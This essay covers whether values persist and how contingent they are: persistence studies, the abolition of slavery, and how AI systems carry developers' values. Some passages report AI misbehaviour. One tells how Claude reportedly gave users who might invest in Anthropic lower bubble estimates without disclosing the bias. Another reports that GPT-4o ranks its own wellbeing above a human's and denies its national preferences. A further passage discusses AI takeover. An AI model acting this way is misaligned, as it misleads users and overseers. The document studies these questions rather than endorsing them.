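Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that fewer women have paid jobs today in countries whose people's ancestors used ploughs. Ploughing requires more upper-body strength than farming with hand tools, so it may have given men more power within the household and encouraged the belief that women belong at home. Sevilla estimated the link between plough use and women's employment at 0.32 standard deviations, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the five outcomes the paper tested.

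Children of immigrants live in one country but have parents from many, so comparing them helps separate the effects of upbringing from those of surroundings. Sevilla studied almost 80,000 daughters of immigrants in the United States and found practically no link between plough use in their mothers' countries of origin and whether the daughters worked. If the plough has a lasting effect, it may be mainly through a country's economy or institutions, which emigrants leave behind.

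Sevilla found better evidence of transmission through families in a paper by Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon on the African slave trade. Most slave catchers were Africans, so parents had good reason to teach their children to be wary of neighbours and even relatives. In a 2005 survey, people whose ethnic groups had lost more members to the trade reported less trust. Among the roughly 43% of respondents who had moved away from their ancestral home, their ancestors' exposure to the slave trade mattered about three times as much for trust as the exposure of the place where they now lived.

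Sevilla's rough average across the papers was 0.28 standard deviations for the correlations and 0.11 for the few estimates meant to isolate cause and effect.

### The dispute over spatial correlation

Neighbouring places resemble one another in climate, wealth, religion and much else. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly argued that this could explain why so many studies find strong links between past and present. Two unrelated things that both vary gradually across a map will often appear connected.

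In a later paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns. They generated each town's "historical" and "modern" values separately, so that neither could affect the other, but gave nearby towns similar values. With no correction for this similarity, 38% of their simulations showed a link that researchers would normally call statistically significant, when the figure should be about 5%. The rate is so high because 250 towns that resemble their neighbours provide much less information than 250 independent ones.

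In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three simple checks for geographical trends to 25 published studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

Voth (2020) replied in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* that Kelly had chosen unfavourable tests. The German study used five measures of modern antisemitism, but Kelly tested only the Nazi vote in 1928. For attacks on synagogues in 1938, random spatial noise did better than the medieval pogroms only 2% of the time. Voth also objected that Kelly used the first and simplest analysis from each paper, although later analyses in the papers controlled for geography. In a study of Protestantism and education in nineteenth-century Prussia, noise beat the real explanation 56% of the time in the simple analysis but only 1% of the time in the full one.

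Conley and Kelly partly answered these objections. They re-ran 30 studies, using the version of each analysis with the most controls and adding a flexible adjustment for geographical trends. Only two results remained significant at the 5% level. The 30 studies included five of the seven papers that Sevilla had reviewed, none of which remained significant. For the German study, however, they again used the Nazi vote as the outcome, so Voth's objection to that choice still applies.

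| Study | Sevilla's estimate of the link (standard deviations) | Conley and Kelly's p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Medieval pogroms and later antisemitism | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Plough use and women's paid work | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Slave trade and mistrust | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The two columns come from somewhat different analyses. For example, Sevilla's figure for Germany is about violence.

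The two sides now agree more about the problem than they did in 2020. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showed that very strong spatial dependence can produce false results even with the usual corrections, which Voth had defended as adequate. Voth has since helped to write software that applies Müller and Watson's methods, as has Sascha Becker, who co-wrote the Prussian study. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026) describe the software in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*.

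Sevilla's verdict of "moderate evidence" now looks somewhat too strong. But Conley and Kelly warn that a link can be real even if it is not statistically significant. In their view, the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and the available data are not enough to tell which. Their results therefore do not prove that old values leave no trace.

### A measurable trace and one that matters

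Even if all of Sevilla's estimates are correct, they show that some effects are detectable after centuries, not that those effects are large. In a simple analysis, the share of variation a cause explains is the square of its effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.11 therefore explains about 1% of the differences between places, and even a correlation of 0.28 explains only about 8%.

A difference in values between places can also outlast the values themselves. Voth points out that attitudes to homosexuality, women's work and sex before marriage have changed beyond recognition in about 40 years. Suppose 20% of people in one region and 30% in another once approved of married women working, and 85% and 88% do now. An economist could still detect the old difference, but the majority view has reversed in both regions, so anyone who wanted to preserve the original values would consider this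 a failure.

However, comparisons between places can miss some of history's largest effects, because an event that changed attitudes equally everywhere would leave no difference between places. The studies therefore cannot measure how much of today's morality depends on events that affected the entire world.

They also provide little evidence about how quickly effects fade. Sevilla found no clear relationship between the size of an effect and the time since its cause, but seven papers on different subjects could hardly reveal one. Voth discusses more direct evidence. Germans who grew up under communism are more likely to favour redistribution, and researchers expect young people in the east to take one to two generations to converge fully with the west. Even this may overstate the effect of communist rule, because eastern Germany already had lower church attendance and more women in work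 than the west before 1945.

Families alone probably could not carry an attitude for 600 years. In another German study that Voth describes, parents' willingness to take risks and trust others explained 7% to 11% of the variation in these traits among their adult children, a correlation of about 0.3. If each generation learned only from the one before, the correlation with great-grandparents would be about 0.03, and after ten generations almost nothing would remain. Values that last for centuries must have other support, such as schools, churches, laws or neighbours who share them. Voth adds that this calculation may understate transmission, since grandchildren resemble their grandparents more than it implies.

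Sometimes the past leaves a memory that affects politics only when somebody later uses it. Ottoman armies burned and plundered many Austrian towns in 1529 and 1683. According to research by Ochsner and Roesel that Voth summarises, these towns were no more right-wing than others during the twentieth century. They began to support the far-right Freedom Party more than other towns did only after it campaigned against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005. The effect depended on the party's choice to revive the memory, and might never have appeared without that campaign. A study of recent elections alone would miss this and seem to show hostility persisting for over 300 years.

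### Whether the past is a guide to a world with AGI

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball always settles in the end, in reply to sceptics who expect values to keep changing as they have in the past. The same Forethought essay also compares history to a ball rolling over hills, which may speed up, slow down and change direction before coming to rest in a valley.

The roulette comparison shows that a long period of change can have a permanent result. It does not show that history will settle, because friction stops a roulette ball and nobody knows whether anything will stop values from changing. It also gives the sceptic an argument, because a croupier's throw affects where the ball lands but the croupier cannot choose the slot. If history is like roulette, today's values could have permanent effects that nobody can predict.

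The comparison with hills also leaves open how contingent the final values are. If the landscape has one deep valley, the ball will end up there from almost any starting point. Reflection might similarly lead people with different starting values to the same final ones. If the landscape has many valleys, a small push near the top of a ridge could determine which one the ball ends up in.

The historical studies measure how well values survive when each generation has to teach them to the next. They are therefore a poor guide to what would happen once AI systems could preserve values, but they are more useful for judging whether a value will survive until then. If values become locked in, a change made today needs to last only until that moment. If its effect fades by 1% a year, 82% of it would remain after 20 years, but only 13% after 200. Even an effect that fades within a few centuries could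 become permanent if lock-in came soon. For this purpose, the rapid changes of the past 40 years are more relevant than what happened to medieval prejudices.

AI could also make values change faster before it makes them stable. If a century's worth of social change happened during a ten-year transition, about 37% of the effect would remain afterwards. That would be a serious loss, but far more would remain than the sceptic expects after a million years. The sceptic's argument from fading is therefore much weaker if lock-in is likely within decades, though it remains mostly intact if people never lock in their values or don't do so for many centuries.

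### Not knowing which effects are good

Even a permanent effect is a reason to act only if people can tell whether it is likely to be good. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no reasonable person would rely on a forecast that went "beyond a few centuries at most". Tarsney, who quotes the passage, adds that expert predictions about politics and economics are often poor and get worse over longer periods, and that small differences in complex systems can grow into very large ones. However, the forecasting evidence comes from much shorter periods than the ones in dispute, because nobody has a collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

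Philosophers call the resulting problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued in 2000 that almost everything we do has vast effects we cannot foresee, partly because small changes in people's lives alter which children they have, and therefore which descendants follow. The effects we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could choose acts by their overall consequences.

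One reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant in 300 years, but so might walking past. With no reason to think either more likely, we can ignore both possibilities. In 2016, Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for such simple cases but not for what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect long-run effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

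Attempts to change values seem to belong to the complex kind. Suppose a campaign persuades AI developers to train their systems to care about animals. The systems might end factory farming and later extend the same concern to digital minds. They might instead protect wild habitats in which vast numbers of animals starve, or the campaign might provoke a backlash that makes concern for animals unpopular. None of these outcomes is far-fetched, and the good and bad ones do not obviously cancel out.

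Long persistence makes the difficulty worse. Suppose the campaign's effect lasts a million years and is worth either plus one or minus one unit a year. The campaign's expected value is plus 2,000 units if the chance that the effect is good is 50.1%, and minus 2,000 if the chance is 49.9%. Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

The implications depend on how one treats uncertainty. Tarsney assumes that a rational person can give every possibility a precise probability, so there is always a best guess to act on, even if it is fragile. Someone who thinks the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, say from 40% to 60%, may get no answer about whether the campaign is worthwhile. But the range will be wider for some values than for others. We can be more confident that a lasting taste for cruelty would be bad than that a particular rule about wild animals would be good.

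Not knowing the effects of our actions is also different from lacking the power to change the future. Tarsney imagines an ordinary person who knew the true probability of every result of every possible action. This person could almost certainly improve the distant future by writing a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to make them follow it. Tarsney concludes that if we cannot do the same, it is because we know too little. On this view, the values in place at the AI transition could be highly contingent on what people do now, even if nobody can identify the actions that matter.

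### Extinction and AI takeover

Many people who doubt that values have predictable long-run effects make an exception for human extinction. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it seems to change the distant future regardless of what happens to people's values. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that this exception is harder to defend than it looks.

If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, there might be a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Together, these figures imply only about a 25% chance that our region would stay empty. Someone who doesn't know whether the replacements would be better or worse than humans, and so treats them as equally good, should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than someone who assumes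 nobody would replace us.

The argument has more force against people who worry about AI taking power from humans. AI systems that did so would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. The universe would not be empty, so the usual long-run reason to prevent a takeover is that the AI systems' civilisation would be worse than ours. But that is a prediction about how the values in control this century will affect the distant future, and the sceptic says nobody can make such predictions. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept one about AI systems while refusing to predict the long-run effects of the United States or China coming to dominate the world.

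A sceptic can still consistently oppose an AI takeover because it might kill or oppress people alive now. This reason does not depend on the long-run future, and for most people it is enough.

The sceptic might also reply that AI systems could differ from humans far more than Americans and Chinese people differ from each other, which would make the comparison easier. This is reasonable, but a sceptic who says it gives up the general claim that values have no predictable long-run effects. The disagreement is then over how different two sets of values must be before anyone can judge which would lead to a better future. MacAskill replies that futures under human control probably also vary dramatically in value. If so, the outcome of a contest between human governments would matter more, but we still wouldn't know which side to prefer.

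## Was past moral change contingent? The abolition of slavery

No country today lets one person own another, so comparing countries reveals little about how contingent the abolition of slavery was. At the end of the eighteenth century, well over three quarters of the world's people lived in slavery or serfdom, according to an estimate by the historian Adam Hochschild that MacAskill cites in the endnotes to What We Owe The Future. Abolition is MacAskill's main historical example of a contingent moral change, and he argues that slavery might still be legal and widespread if history had gone differently.

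### From Quaker meetings to a worldwide ban

People objected to slavery long before the eighteenth century, but usually only to the enslavement of a particular group. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas opposed enslaving Native Americans and at first recommended using enslaved Africans instead, which he later regretted. Some rulers also restricted slavery for their own purposes. Wang Mang, who had seized power in China, abolished it in AD 17 to weaken landowning families, but it later returned.

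A lasting campaign against slavery itself began among the Quakers, a pacifist Christian group with no priesthood to silence dissenters. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slavery in 1688. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown said in an 80,000 Hours interview that the Quakers first argued among themselves about what being a Quaker required. By the 1770s they had decided that slaveholders could not remain members. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, sent pamphlets and books around the American colonies and England to persuade people outside the group.

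In 1787 campaigners in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, made its cause his life's work. Parliament received a great many petitions and people across Britain boycotted sugar grown by slaves, but a conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted progress for some years. After the prime minister, William Pitt, died in 1806, several long-standing opponents of the slave trade joined a new government. That government lasted only about a year, but Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 while it was in office.

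Many campaigners expected slavery itself to decline once the trade had ended. It did not, and Parliament did not pass the act abolishing it until 1833. By then the Reform Act of 1832 had brought in members more sympathetic to abolition, and a rebellion in Jamaica had convinced many people in Britain that slavery would lead to further bloodshed. The government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending.

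Britain also pressed other countries to end their slave trades. In 1814 the foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, seemed ready to let France resume its trade. Campaigners gathered about 750,000 names on petitions in little more than a month, and Castlereagh then used threats and bribes to obtain an agreement against the trade. The Royal Navy enforced such agreements at sea. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that this effort cost Britain almost 2% of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867. Even so, Ethiopia abolished slavery only in 1942, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1980.

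### Whether slavery was already dying

If slavery was becoming unprofitable, the campaigners may only have brought its end forward. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known argument of this kind in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that American independence had made Britain less committed to its Caribbean colonies, that those colonies were producing too much sugar by 1806, and that support for free trade was growing. The campaigners were skilful, but on this account they succeeded because Britain's economic interests had changed.

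In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher showed that the slave economy was still thriving. Britain's sugar consumption rose by more than a third between 1787 and 1805–06, and its colonies were then producing about 55% of the world's sugar. Emancipation was also expensive for British consumers, who paid 48% more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no slaveholders in the Americas who had given up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

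This is strong evidence against the idea that slavery was collapsing, but it does not rule out economic causes of abolition. Wyman-McCarthy points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Williams's argument about free-market ideas has held up better than his argument about falling profits. Brown also accepts that some colonies, such as Barbados, had become less profitable, and that a shrinking share of the British elite depended on slavery by the 1820s.

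*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in *Logos*, accuses MacAskill of dismissing Williams without serious discussion. It objects that MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn describes his findings as consistent with a strong version of the "Williams thesis". But Williams claimed both that profits from slavery helped pay for the Industrial Revolution and that economic change then ended slavery, and a historian can accept the first claim while rejecting the second. MacAskill's endnotes give the historian David Brion Davis's list of scholars who reject Williams's explanation of abolition, and the list includes Blackburn.

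Even if slavery was profitable in 1833, it could have disappeared later as machines replaced workers. MacAskill replies that farmers in the American South did not widely use machines to harvest cotton and sugar cane until after the Second World War. Slaves have also worked as servants, soldiers, craftsmen and government officials, and owners have used them for sex and to display wealth. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers in an industrial economy. These examples show that industry and forced labour can coexist, but they are weaker evidence that slavery would have stayed common for centuries. MacAskill accepts that mechanisation might have reduced the share of people in slavery.

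### What the American Revolution changed

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown asks why a movement against slavery began in Britain in the 1780s and not earlier. Disapproval of slavery cannot fully explain the timing, because it was much older. Roman and medieval lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature, and Europeans had long talked about natural rights without extending them to enslaved Africans.

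In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with *Asterisk* magazine, Brown argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for an antislavery movement but did not cause one. American colonists appealed to natural rights in their dispute with Parliament. British writers replied that slaveholders had no right to demand liberty, and the colonists blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Few people on either side wanted to free anyone, and most had previously accepted slavery as the way the world worked. But by blaming each other for it, they treated it as something people had chosen and could be guilty of, which meant that opposing it could be a sign of virtue.

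Defeat in America also led some of the British elite to ask what had gone wrong with their empire. Several groups found that attacking the slave trade helped them with other aims. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, for example, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their group's identity. Clarkson hoped to make a name for himself. Brown does not think these motives made them insincere.

Brown expects that without the Revolution, British politicians would have been reluctant to provoke American and Caribbean planters, who would still have belonged to one empire and could have presented any attack on slavery as a threat to every colony's rights. He thinks Massachusetts might have outlawed slaveholding anyway.

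The historian David Eltis gives more weight to the spread of liberal ideas, which made slavery harder to defend consistently. Brown has moved a little in this direction, telling *Asterisk* that he now gives more weight than he did in the book to two cultural changes. People had come to ridicule the old legal argument that slavery was a merciful alternative to killing prisoners of war, and had begun to value strong feelings such as horror at cruelty. The more these changes mattered, the more likely it is that a movement would have arisen without the Revolution.

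### What Brown claims about contingency

Brown has given different accounts of how contingent abolition was. In *Moral Capital* he called the British movement "a historical accident", but he later took back the word "accident" in conversation with MacAskill. He told 80,000 Hours that, given the state of the world in the eighteenth century, the changes of the nineteenth were "very unlikely". In *Asterisk* he said that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but added, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent."

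The difference is partly about which event he has in mind. Brown told 80,000 Hours that by contingency he mainly means that a movement was unlikely to start. Once one existed, he said, success became much more likely because each generation could take up the fight again. He also thinks that after the Revolution people could no longer treat slavery as nobody's responsibility, although that did not guarantee a campaign against the British slave trade in the 1780s. His two descriptions of the nineteenth-century outcome are still hard to reconcile completely, and quoting only the first would make him sound more certain than he is.

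Brown also doubts that anyone can work out what would have happened instead. He thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. He says there is no way to know how it would have developed, and that historians' gifts are "retrospective, not prospective".

### Where MacAskill goes further

MacAskill is more willing to estimate how often slavery would survive if history were rerun many times to today's level of technology. In the endnotes to What We Owe The Future, he considers it more likely than not that at least 1% of the world's people would be enslaved in 10 to 90 of 100 reruns. This range is wide enough that abolition could have been either very likely or very unlikely.

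The 1% threshold is also lower than it may sound. According to a 2018 estimate in the same endnotes, about 0.5% of the world's people are in forced labour or forced marriage. MacAskill's definition of slavery would not cover all of them, but it does cover people whom others treat as property without any legal right to do so. A rerun could therefore pass the threshold even if no country permitted slavery.

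In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill*, Patel asked whether societies' quick recoveries from disasters suggest that contingency matters little. MacAskill replied that it does matter little for technology and economic growth in the long run, because a single growing society would eventually make up most of the world economy. He thinks moral progress is much more contingent, and that good moral arguments only weakly influence what people believe. But he was more cautious in remarks quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, saying that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

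According to Wyman-McCarthy, Brown and MacAskill differ mainly in emphasis. Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain's loss of the American colonies, whereas MacAskill stresses the choices activists made. Both think abolition needed the right people at the right time. MacAskill highlights Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados and staged dramatic protests against Quaker slaveholders. MacAskill keeps a picture of Lay beside his monitor and encourages readers to be as willing as Lay was to endure ridicule.

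Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery and neglects revolution, war and payments to slaveholders. Schliesser notes that MacAskill's book never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. The complaint about payments is too strong, because MacAskill does discuss Britain's £20 million payment to slaveholders, though mainly to show how costly abolition was. The complaint about war is more serious, because the United States ended slavery through a civil war. Even if activists were necessary there, persuasion was not enough.

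*What We Owe the Past* adds that MacAskill separates Lay's opposition to slavery from the rest of his politics. Marcus Rediker, the biographer MacAskill relies on, presents Lay as rejecting the values of the marketplace altogether. Abolition succeeded, but most of Lay's wider programme failed. His example shows that an eccentric can be far ahead of others on one question, and suggests that activists have little control over which of their values spread.

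### One wave and no second trial

According to the show notes for Brown's 80,000 Hours interview, a persistent effort to ban slavery got going only once in history, which is "a big clue" that abolition was contingent. If abolition had been inevitable, similar movements would probably have arisen independently in several places.

The absence of earlier lasting movements against slavery is real but limited evidence that abolition was contingent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every century had a 2% chance of producing such a movement. There would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 5,000 years, and if something had prevented the British movement, the chance of another within two centuries would have been only 4%. Suppose instead that the chance was almost zero until printing, voluntary societies and elected assemblies became common, and then rose to 50% a century. The earlier record would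 look the same, but the chance of another movement within two centuries would have been 75%.

The timing slightly favours the second possibility. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Brown, pointed out that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first mass movement against slavery just happened to begin in the country that was starting to industrialise. Brown rejects the idea that wealth makes people more humane, since the richest countries of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. But he thinks historians have not settled how industrialisation and the movement against slavery were connected. If he had to defend an economic explanation, he would look at people who were rich enough to take part in politics but too poor to own slaves.

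Other groups might also have started a later movement. Methodists and other evangelicals resented plantation owners who stopped them from preaching to slaves, and Brown thinks this resentment could have become another route to abolition. Muslim revival movements in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders, but they did so to protect fellow believers and did not reject slavery in general.

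French abolitionism was not fully independent of the British movement. Montesquieu and Condorcet condemned slavery, but Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the main French abolitionist society after meeting Clarkson in London. France abolished slavery in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it permanently only in 1848. These reversals suggest that antislavery ideas had too little support in France to make the first abolition last.

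Brown says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is a difficult case for this claim. Enslaved people there began their revolution in 1791, and France decreed abolition in 1794, 13 years before Britain ended even its slave trade. The revolution shows that British activists were not the only people who could end slavery, though it does not show that other revolts were likely to succeed, since slaves had rebelled throughout history without ending slavery for long.

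It is also hard to use later moral changes as further trials. Brown argues that the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the one against slavery, and that the American civil rights movement helped make the gay rights movement possible. If so, these successes partly resulted from abolition. They make the antislavery movement more significant, but they are little evidence of whether people would have started such movements without it.

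### How the answer depends on the event

The table below uses invented numbers to compare the contingency (Con) of abolition on four events. It assumes that slavery is illegal worldwide for 1,000 years in actual history. "Never" means that slavery would not have been illegal worldwide in any of those years.

| Event removed | What would have happened instead | Expected years lost | Con |
|---|---|---|---|
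| Clarkson's work | Others succeed 10 years later | 10 | 0.01 |
| Parliament's vote in 1833 | Abolition comes 50 years later | 50 | 0.05 |
| The American Revolution | 80% chance of a 100-year delay, 20% chance of never | 280 | 0.28 |
| British pressure on other countries | 50% chance of a 100-year delay, 50% chance of never | 550 | 0.55 |

Historians disagree about how much abolition depended on particular people and events. Brown considers Clarkson the most decisive individual but does not claim to know what would have happened without him. The historian Michael Taylor thinks that emancipation could have taken decades longer if it had failed in 1833, partly because two leading campaigners, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, were dead by 1838. The campaigner Thomas Fowell Buxton reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within 70 years.

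Most of the Revolution's Con comes from the 20% chance that abolition would otherwise never have happened. History provides the least evidence for that number, since nobody can observe a world without the Revolution.

A value lock-in could make a delay in abolition permanent. MacAskill suggests that abolition might have been contingent over centuries or even millennia, which would have left time for a lock-in to happen first.

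The answer also depends on what counts as abolition. Legal ownership of people has ended, but Brown points out that governments and employers have often used forced labour that differed from slavery only in name. In 1901 Mississippi began setting up Parchman Farm, a prison where guards drove convicts to pick cotton under threat of whipping, and its worst practices continued until the 1970s. The legal ban may be very persistent, but its significance depends on how much forced labour it prevents.

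### What carries over to the AI transition

British influence after 1815 is good evidence that a dominant country can spread its norms. Brown doubts that Portugal, France or the Netherlands would have had domestic movements against their slave trades without British pressure, and he compares Britain's role then to the United States' role today. If one country leads in AI, its values could similarly influence other countries.

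But leadership did not determine which norm Britain would spread. Britain had been one of the largest slave-trading powers, and it opposed the trade abroad only after campaigners had won at home. It could instead have used its navy to protect slave ships. Knowing who leads in AI would therefore not be enough to predict which values will spread, because the leader's politics might still change. European governments later used the fight against slavery as an excuse to colonise Africa, so a norm that spreads widely can still be used for purposes its supporters never intended.

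Abolition also shows that people often don't act on their values. Many people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of meat though he considers his reasons indefensible, and that he walks past homeless people on winter mornings in New York. He thinks this is how people normally behave and that movements are the exception. A survey showing that most people care about animals or digital minds would therefore be weak evidence that anyone will protect them when AI transforms the economy.

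People act more readily when they have little to lose. Quakers became important abolitionists in Pennsylvania, where slavery existed but the economy did not depend on it. They never did in Barbados, where the economy depended on slavery. In Britain, signing a petition against slavery required no sacrifice and made people feel virtuous. Yet the British public later paid for emancipation through taxes and higher sugar prices, so people can sometimes keep a commitment they made when it required little of them, even after it becomes expensive. For values at the AI transition, it is therefore useful to secure commitments before powerful industries depend on breaking them. Success is still possible afterwards, since the movement against the slave trade began when the trade was at its height.

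Two differences limit the comparison with animals. First, enslaved people helped to end slavery by running away, rebelling and describing what they had suffered, whereas animals cannot organise or testify. Second, the campaigners had almost 50 years between the founding of their society and emancipation, and they could try again after each defeat. If AI changes society within a decade, a movement that needs several attempts may run out of time.

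The history of abolition also doesn't show which events to watch. When Parliament taxed printed paper in the American colonies in 1765, an opponent of slavery would have had little reason to think the resulting dispute would help the cause. The future of today's values may depend just as heavily on a dispute over AI that seems unrelated to them.

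## Whose values AI systems carry, and how firmly

Quakers, petitions, laws and the Royal Navy carried opposition to slavery across generations and borders. AI systems can carry values in a new way, because a company can train one system to refuse cruel requests, or to give both sides of a political argument, and then run it in a vast number of conversations at once. If such systems later staff governments and companies, their dispositions could matter more than what most citizens believe.

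In this section, a model's values are the stable patterns in what it chooses, recommends and refuses, whether or not it has any experiences. Researchers can already test how contingent and how persistent these values are. They can compare systems from different developers to see whether other builders would have produced other values, and they can put a trained system in an unfamiliar situation to check whether it still behaves as its developer intended.

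### What developers write down

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training, so its wording affects what the models do. The lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who doubts that people would reach the same values after reflection. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, and several Claude models also contributed.

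Other people would probably have written something different, so the text is highly contingent. But this matters in the long run only if a different text produces models that behave differently and later revisions do not undo the difference.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI introduced the Spec in May 2024 and made a major revision in February 2025, after outside feedback and further research of its own. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the revision, stressed customisability, transparency and the freedom to explore and debate ideas, within limits meant to prevent real harm.

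A model with a settled character carries its developer's values wherever people use it, but a model that users can reshape carries its users' values. For example, an egg producer and an animal charity could set up the same customisable model to give opposite advice about hens.

The companies also differ over digital minds. Anthropic argues in its constitution that people need to ask whether sophisticated AI systems could be conscious and have moral rights. Fortune (2026) called this public position unusual for a technology company and said it sets Anthropic further apart from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also has a team that studies whether its models could be conscious. If the companies' models also differ in this way, the standing of digital minds could depend quite heavily on which company leads in AI.

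In China, the government sets some of the values. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Such a rule might change only what a model says in public, or it might also change how the model weighs outcomes when it makes decisions. Comparing what models say with what they choose could help distinguish these possibilities.

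None of these texts is fixed. Anthropic has said that the constitution reflects its current thinking, including on consciousness, and will evolve. Publishing each version at least lets outsiders see what has changed. But in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to the public, it should have written a version that suits the public better.

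### What surveys of models find

Models can also pick up values that nobody wrote down. Qureshi summarises an example from an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates to those who said they might invest in Anthropic. It did not do so for those who mentioned Google or OpenAI, and it did not disclose the bias.

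To measure models' values more systematically, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. They then looked for a set of numbers, or utilities, that would predict each model's choices.

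Larger models chose more consistently. A model contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of options formed such a cycle. More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

Part of the growing similarity may come from the measurement. Weaker models answer more randomly, which can hide values they share. Suppose two models have the same values, but each one's measured utilities correlate at only 0.5 with those values. If the errors are independent, the two sets of measurements will correlate at 0.25 with each other. If measured utilities in better models correlate at 0.9 with the same values, the correlation between the two sets will rise to 0.81, although the values have not changed. The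 most capable models would still be alike, but the rise in measured similarity would not show that values converge as models grow.

A list of 500 outcomes may also contain many that almost anyone would rank the same way, so political questions are a harder test. Mazeika and colleagues measured AI models' preferences over 150 American policy proposals and compared them with the views of more than 30 politicians and party averages, as simulated by a language model. Most of the AI models clustered closely, which fits earlier reports that models lean to the left.

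Some of the other results show preferences that no developer would put in writing. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

These exchange rates are less reliable than they look. The researchers assumed that the utility of saving N lives in a country is a × ln(N) + b, where a is how much the number of lives matters to the model and b is how much it favours the country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). A difference of 2.3 in b gives a rate of about 10 if a is 1, but about 100 if a is 0.5. A model that gave little weight to the number of lives could therefore seem to value one country's people far more than another's when it only slightly favoured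 that country.

It is also uncertain whether the utilities predict behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the utilities reflect more than a habit of picking "A" or "B", but answering a hypothetical question is very different from running a hospital or a police force. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and developers have replaced them several times since.

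If the similarity is real, AI values are less contingent on any one developer. If OpenAI had never existed, another company might have trained a model on much the same text, and that model might have had much the same politics. The values would instead depend on the text, and therefore on who wrote things down, in which languages and about what.

However, shared data is only one possible explanation, since companies also copy one another's methods. Developers can also deliberately make models differ. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about the values they were meant to have, before the usual training on good behaviour. Two models with identical training on behaviour could still adopt different values if they had first trained on different documents. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated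 citizens' assembly, whose members were based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations outside its training.

The models of early 2025 may therefore have been alike partly because developers had not tried very hard to make them different. If companies now rely more on documents such as the constitution, the choices of a few authors could matter more relative to shared training data. A survey of current models could test this. It could also compare how much weight different companies' models give to the interests of a chicken or a fish, which would be fairly direct evidence of how much concern for animals depends on who leads in AI.

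### Whether trained values hold

A developer that wants its models to care about animals cannot train them on every situation where this would matter. The value has to carry over from the training examples to cases nobody foresaw, which researchers call generalisation.

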